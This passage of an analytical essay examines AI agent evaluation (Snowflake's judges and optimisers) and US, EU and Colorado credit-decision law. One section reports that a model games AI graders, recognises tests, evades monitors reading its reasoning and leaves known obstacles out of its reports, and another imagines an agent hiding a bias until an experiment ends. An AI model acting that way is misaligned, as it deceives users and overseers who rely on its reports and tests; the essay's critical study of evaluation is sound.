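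A high detection rate is also less useful if the judges raise many false alarms. The judge for plan quality found 10 of the 14 errors in its category but flagged 17 other items, so only 37% of its flags were correct. Jia and colleagues explain that the judges sometimes found real errors that the experts had missed, and that the scoring counts these as mistakes by the judges. But their accuracy figures add up only if the experts had marked all 27 flagged items as errors, which would make the 17 real errors of another type. In that case, the 37% does not show how often the judge flags something when nothing is wrong, which a company would need to know before relying on the judge.

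The researchers also ran two of the judges on 17 logs from Snowflake's own data agent. The judges' scores agreed with human scores 82% of the time. The judges found recurring errors that the team traced to flaws in the agent's design, and its developers then changed the design. The test was small, but it is an example of evaluation leading to a repair, which is the benefit Datta promises.

### Automating the repairs

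Snowflake then used an AI system to make the repairs as well. Its *CoCoEvolve*, published in June 2026, describes a method in which a coding agent proposes a change to another AI system, tests it, keeps it if the scores improve, and repeats the process. Many earlier optimisers asked a language model for a new version and tested it only afterwards, but this coding agent can query the live database and correct its draft before submitting it.

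The main test was DABStep, a set of 450 questions about payment data. In June, CoCoEvolve raised an agent's score on the hard questions from 22% to 89.9%, but the agent could simply have been fitted to those questions. In October, Yoo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems*, which Datta co-wrote, by tuning the agent on 300 questions and holding back the other 150. On the hard questions it had not seen, the score rose from 8% to 92.8%, not far below the 96.4% on the questions used for tuning. The best rival method reached 78.4%. The improvement carried over to new questions, but the test did not cover drift, because all the questions came from the same benchmark.

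Much of the gain came from changing the agent's tools as well as its instructions. An optimiser called GEPA rewrote only the instructions, and its agent still added up 26 transaction fees itself and got 19.51 instead of the correct 19.36. CoCoEvolve gave its agent a database procedure that does the calculation.

A repair can also break something that used to work. CoCoEvolve records which versions solved which tasks, so that the coding agent can look for such losses and recover an earlier fix. This applies Datta's case for repeated testing to every change a developer makes. Repeated testing is also needed because results can vary even when nothing has changed. When Yoo and colleagues reran an unchanged prompt on a set of mathematics problems, between 17% and 27% of the answers switched between right and wrong. A team that ran each version only once could easily mistake this random variation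 for an improvement.

### When the score becomes the target

The more a company tunes a system to a score, the more it matters whether the score measures the right thing. DABStep's questions have definite answers, so a persuasive style doesn't raise a system's score. Scores from judges that work without an answer key are easier to inflate. For example, a system could raise its groundedness score by copying long passages from its source, even if they don't help the reader.

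The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees this tendency in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model is "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", even where that differs from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but it describes the risk well.

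Developers can also tune the judges to the wrong target. Jia and colleagues used an optimiser to raise the plan-quality judge's agreement with itself across runs from 0.63 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But a judge that gave every plan full marks would also agree with itself perfectly, so only a comparison with human scores can show whether a more consistent judge is a better one.

Holding back test questions, as Yoo and colleagues did, protects against fitting a system to particular examples. It does not help if the judge has the same weakness on every question, so people still need to check a sample of its verdicts. Datta's warning about developers who test their own models also applies here, because Snowflake's researchers built and tested these judges themselves. They used public datasets, which makes the work easier for others to repeat.

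### Models that notice tests

OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), raises a different problem. The model "showed more signs of evaluation awareness", meaning recognition that it is being tested, than its predecessor, according to the summary quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This makes a good test result harder to interpret, although it does not prove that the model behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Mowshowitz argues that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future versions will always recognise when they are being tested.

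This strengthens Datta's case for evaluation after release, because a company that monitors real use does not have to rely on staged tests. But in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

Agent GPA has an advantage here over checking only the final answer. If an agent could not open a file, the log of its tool calls should show the failure even if its report does not. But the agent writes the plan and reasoning in the log, so a judge that uses them is relying on the agent's honesty.

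### Can these tests reveal misaligned goals?

The failures Datta discusses are mostly wrong answers, unfair decisions and wasted money. He does not mention catastrophic risk from AI in the interview or in his 2022 article, but two sources are too few to show what he thinks about it. A common concern among people who worry about such risks is that a capable system might have a misaligned goal, meaning one that its developers and users did not intend.

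Agent GPA can catch an agent that openly departs from its task. Jia and colleagues cite a stock-trading simulation in which every agent drifted from its original goal to some extent. However, the judges measure success against the user's stated goal, so they may miss an agent that has another aim but serves the user well most of the time.

Suppose a company uses an agent to recommend suppliers, and the agent favours one firm whenever two offers are close. Each recommendation answers the question, documents support it, and the agent follows a sensible plan. Every judge could give the agent full marks, because the bias shows only across many decisions.

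Datta's earlier research provides a better test for this case. AdFisher changed one setting and compared the ads that followed. The company could swap the two firms' names, leave the offers unchanged, and run the agent again. If the agent still recommends the same name, it is not judging the offers on their merits. But somebody has to suspect that the name affects the recommendation before they can test it, and an agent that detected the experiment might choose fairly until it was over.

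## Accountability duties and AI regulation

In his 2020 article for INFORMS, Datta argues that two US statutes already oblige lenders to explain and check their models. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute mistakes in their credit files, and Datta infers that companies must be open about how they reach credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and obliges lenders to give reasons when they turn people down. Datta concludes that lenders who use complex models need explanation tools.

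Datta is right that lenders must give reasons, but that duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act alone and requires less than he suggests.

### What a lender must tell a rejected applicant

The Fair Credit Reporting Act mainly helps people find and correct bad data. A lender that rejects an applicant because of a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, disclose any credit score it used, and tell her she can get a free copy and dispute errors. The lender must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it, but none of these disclosures explains how the lender decided.

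A loan applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its information. Suppose a lender rejects a woman because she has paid her rent late. If a credit reporting agency supplied the record, she has all the rights above. If her landlord supplied it, the lender only has to disclose the nature of the information, and only if she asks in writing within 60 days. This difference matters more as lenders look beyond credit reports. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

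The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a rejected applicant the right to the "specific reasons" for the decision. The lender either sends the reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. Datta calls the lender's notice an "adverse impact notice", but the legal term is "adverse action notice". The slip could mislead readers because the notice concerns one applicant, while "adverse impact" is another name for disparate impact, which concerns groups.

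The Act defines adverse action as refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of existing credit, or refusing to lend in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested. Datta's example of a missing explanation may fall outside this definition. His example is a woman whose limit on Apple's credit card, according to 2019 news reports, was far below her husband's. The definition doesn't cover receiving less credit than someone else, so the lender may not have owed her reasons unless she had asked for substantially more than she got.

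The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, sets out the details in Regulation B, under *§ 1002.9 Notifications* and the official comments on that section. The lender must give the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe the factors it considered. It cannot just tell an applicant that her score was too low. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly.

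Datta writes that a notice should explain why Jane was denied credit "when compared to a set of people who were approved". The official comments allow such a comparison but do not require it. For scoring systems, they describe two acceptable methods. The lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with everyone who applied, and report the factors on which she fell furthest short. The two methods can identify different factors, as these hypothetical scores show.

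| | Jane | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| Income | 15 | 28 | 26 |

Compared with people who just passed, Jane falls 13 points short on income and 10 on payment history, so income is her largest shortfall. Payment history is the largest when she is compared with all applicants, because she falls 18 points short on it and 11 on income. The lender could list both, and the comments suggest that up to four reasons may be useful. But if it gave only the largest, its choice of comparison group would determine what Jane tried to improve.

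The rule does not require a particular tool. A lender with a simple points system can find its reasons by subtraction, as above, so Datta's argument holds only for lenders that choose a complex model. Buying an explanation tool does not guarantee that those lenders comply. If the tool gave a score of zero to an input that decided the case, the lender could leave out a principal reason, which the rule forbids.

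Datta also overstates what the law requires in two places. He says lenders must prove they ignored protected traits, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a statistically sound scoring system consider age, as long as it does not count age against elderly applicants. In a passage about regulated companies, he also mentions hiring managers who need to explain why a candidate failed, but the Act's duty to give specific reasons covers only credit.

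### The regulator's position in 2025 and 2026

In May 2022 the CFPB took a position close to Datta's. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reports that the bureau told lenders not to use complex algorithms if they then could not give specific and accurate reasons. The bureau issued this advice as Circular 2022-03 and later issued Circular 2023-03, which dealt with lenders that use AI and the bureau's sample forms for notices. It withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents it lists in *Withdrawn Guidance*.

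The withdrawal removed an official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse lenders from giving reasons. Lenders must still give reasons, because Congress wrote that duty into the statute, and they must report the factors they actually used. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) reports that the bureau issued a similar circular, 2026-03, in May 2026. The description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so Liput may have mistaken the old document for a new one.

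The CFPB made a larger change on disparate impact. US regulators had long held that a lender could break the law without intending to, if its policy had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. In April 2026 the bureau issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), under which it holds that the Act does not authorise such claims. The rule took effect on July 21. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that the bureau had never taken this view, and that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

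Suppose a lender's model rejects more Black applicants because it relies on ZIP codes that add little information about repayment. The CFPB could once have challenged the lender over this effect alone. Under the new rule, it would have to show that the lender treated people differently because of race, for example by choosing ZIP codes as a stand-in. Datta's legal argument for explaining each rejection still holds, but the federal legal reason to measure gaps between groups is now much weaker, although a lender may still want to know about them.

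Courts could reverse the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs have challenged it in a *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). One plaintiff, SolasAI, sells software that tests algorithms for discrimination, so it has a commercial interest like Datta's. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from a group representing these plaintiffs, Rouzer (2026) says the rule also restricts lending programmes meant to reduce racial disparities.

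### Who answers when several parties contribute?

Credit law divides duties fairly clearly. The lender must give the applicant the reasons for its decision, and the reporting agency must handle disputes about its records. These provisions put no duty on the firm that built the model unless it also takes part in lending. Online advertising has no such division of duties, and any of several parties could have caused the gap that Datta's team found in Google's job ads.

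In a 2018 paper, Datta and colleagues, including the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan, examined the legal side of that case, so its arguments are not Datta's alone. They concluded that probably nobody had broken the law. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, bans job ads that indicate a preference for one sex, but only by employers, employment agencies, unions and a few similar bodies. Google and the Barrett Group, the coaching company whose ads mostly reached men, did not appear to be any of these. They noted that some states also forbid helping others to discriminate in employment, which could make Google liable if an employer used its service to target by gender.

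Housing ads were a better test of the platform's responsibility, because the Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory ads applies to everyone, regardless of intent. The obstacle to holding the platform liable is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that other people create. A service loses this protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal.

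Courts let Craigslist keep its protection when users posted discriminatory housing ads, because nothing in its service encouraged them to. Roommates.com lost its protection because it made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and built profiles from the answers. Datta and colleagues argued that choosing who sees an ad can also be a material contribution. They applied this argument to four possible causes of a skewed audience.

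| Cause | Would Section 230 protect the platform? |
|---|---|
| The advertiser selects men | Probably, because the platform only provides a neutral tool |
| The platform's software learns to favour men | No |
| The advertiser picks keywords that favour men | Possibly, depending on how the platform uses them |
| Other advertisers outbid this one for women | Probably not, because the platform still decides who sees the ad |

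The last row is the most debatable. The researchers place responsibility on the platform, which can see rival bids and control who finally receives an ad. An advertiser that wants to reach both sexes equally can do neither. Placing responsibility on the party able to correct the problem fits Datta's own definition of accountability. However, a platform could reply that it sold the space to the highest bidder without considering gender, and a court might not accept the researchers' argument, which relied on earlier cases about other kinds of service.

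In the paper, the researchers do not excuse advertisers. When they ran a housing ad targeted at interests associated with men, 75% of its roughly 23,000 showings went to men. They also found signs that Google's review process did not stop job ads aimed openly at one gender. They wanted platforms to give advertisers a way to reach a mixed audience, and lawmakers to reconsider the narrow scope of Title VII.

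Several causes probably combined in practice, so a regulator or court that wanted to assign responsibility would first have to obtain Google's internal information.

### Datta's forecast of federal rules

In his November 2022 article for KDnuggets, Datta wrote of new regulation that "guardrails are good for everyone in this market" and would help to build trust in AI. He praised the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published that October, as a step in the right direction. The Blueprint called for explanations of automated decisions and protection from discrimination by algorithms, but was not binding. Datta expected the United States to start drafting federal rules in 2023, "similar to those already in effect in the EU and Asia", and told businesses to get ready.

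Datta was wrong about the EU, where the AI Act was still a proposal when he wrote and became law only in 2024. His claim about Asia had more support, since China's rules on recommendation algorithms had taken effect in March 2022.

His forecast for the United States was partly right if "drafting" is taken literally. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told federal agencies to develop AI standards and guidance, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But Datta also wrote that US regulations were "not far off", and four years later Congress had not passed a general AI law. In December 2026 Transformer reported, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, none of which had become law. Even if one passes, it will not be quite what Datta had in mind, because he was writing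 about everyday business uses and these proposals focus on dangerous models.

The claim that guardrails are good for everyone has some support from business, though the source is not independent. Lofred Madzou, TruEra's director of strategy, helped to organise a private discussion among AI executives in September 2022 and summarised it in INFORMS's *Deploying High-Quality and Trustworthy AI* (2022). Some companies in countries without AI rules, including the United States, welcomed the prospect of regulation that would remove bad actors. Madzou also found little evidence that Europe's stricter approach had seriously disadvantaged companies there. But the AI Act was not yet in force, so those companies had not yet had to pay to comply with it.

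### Rules in Europe and Colorado

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as assessing whether individuals are creditworthy. The version passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It does not specify how to calculate which inputs mattered or whom to compare the applicant with, so a European lender could choose almost any method and still argue that its explanation was clear. Regulation B is more specific because it describes two acceptable comparisons. But a law that prescribed one method could lock lenders into a technique that later research showed to be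 unreliable.

Colorado's amended AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This comes closer than federal law to what Datta wanted for rejected applicants. The woman with late rent payments could see and correct mistakes in the record even if it came from her landlord.

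But if a model uses 300 inputs, a customer with a full list of them can check each one for mistakes and still not know which ones led to her rejection. She would need the federal notice for that. The list and the notice are most useful together, because she can use the notice to decide which entries to check first.

The state's Department of Law has since adopted detailed rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Technology, banking and other business groups had asked the attorney general to reconsider the draft, saying it gave too little time to comply and might conflict with existing laws, Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

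### Should companies test themselves?

In the fairness assessments that Datta describes, the company chooses the measure, runs the test and decides what to do about the result, so it can choose a measure that it passes. Suppose a bank approves 90% of men and 75% of women. The disparate impact ratio, which divides the women's approval rate by the men's, is 83%, above the 80% warning level. But the bank rejects 10% of men and 25% of women, so a woman is two and a half times as likely to be turned down. For the same decisions, the bank looks much fairer if it reports only the approvals.

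Regulation can also reward companies for buying tools instead of preventing harm. In 2020, when his company sold tools for explaining decisions, Datta wrote that regulated companies "must have the tools in place" to do so. If a regulator adopted that wording, a bank could comply by installing the software, even if it ignored the results. Regulation B avoids this problem by requiring lenders to give accurate reasons, however they obtain them. Its weakness is that applicants usually can't tell when a plausible reason is false.

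The EU AI Act also leaves much of the checking to companies. It lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess whether their systems meet the requirements, without review by an outside body.

Madzou argued in his summary of the 2022 discussion that compliance alone cannot make AI trustworthy. He thought it futile to give data scientists ethical goals unconnected to the company's business targets. He also expected a backlash from customers or the media to hurt more than a regulator's penalty. Datta had similarly written in 2020 that a team told to care only about accuracy would do so, and that leaders must set the right targets.

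Business targets work best when the harm also hurts the company. A chatbot that gives wrong answers annoys paying customers, who complain or leave. A lender that wrongly rejects 100 people loses some profit, but it never learns that they would have repaid, and they may never learn that the decision was wrong. Customers also can't object to a pattern nobody has noticed, such as the gap in Google's job ads.

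Measurable duties would deal with part of this. A regulator could require lenders to report both approvals and rejections for each protected group, so that no bank could publish only the flattering figure. It could also require the figures to cover real applicants rather than rebalanced training data. If the threshold is fixed at 80%, companies may aim just above it and stop there. Reporting the size of the gap alongside the ratio would make that easier to spot.

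Outside auditors would address the conflict of interest more directly. An auditor who could run a lender's model on inputs she chose could trace the cause of a disparity, which AdFisher could not do from outside. She could also try several comparison groups and check whether the reasons in the notices match what the model did. The SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals in Congress, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies, although it targets the most advanced models, not lenders.

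Datta asked technology companies for access in 2016, but neither his 2020 nor his 2022 article calls for compulsory outside audits. Even compulsory audits could be weak if the company chose and paid the auditor, who would then have a reason to be lenient. Auditors would also need a legal standard to apply. If an auditor reported that a bank approves 52% of women and 68% of men, that gap alone would not oblige the bank to change anything under the CFPB's current rule.
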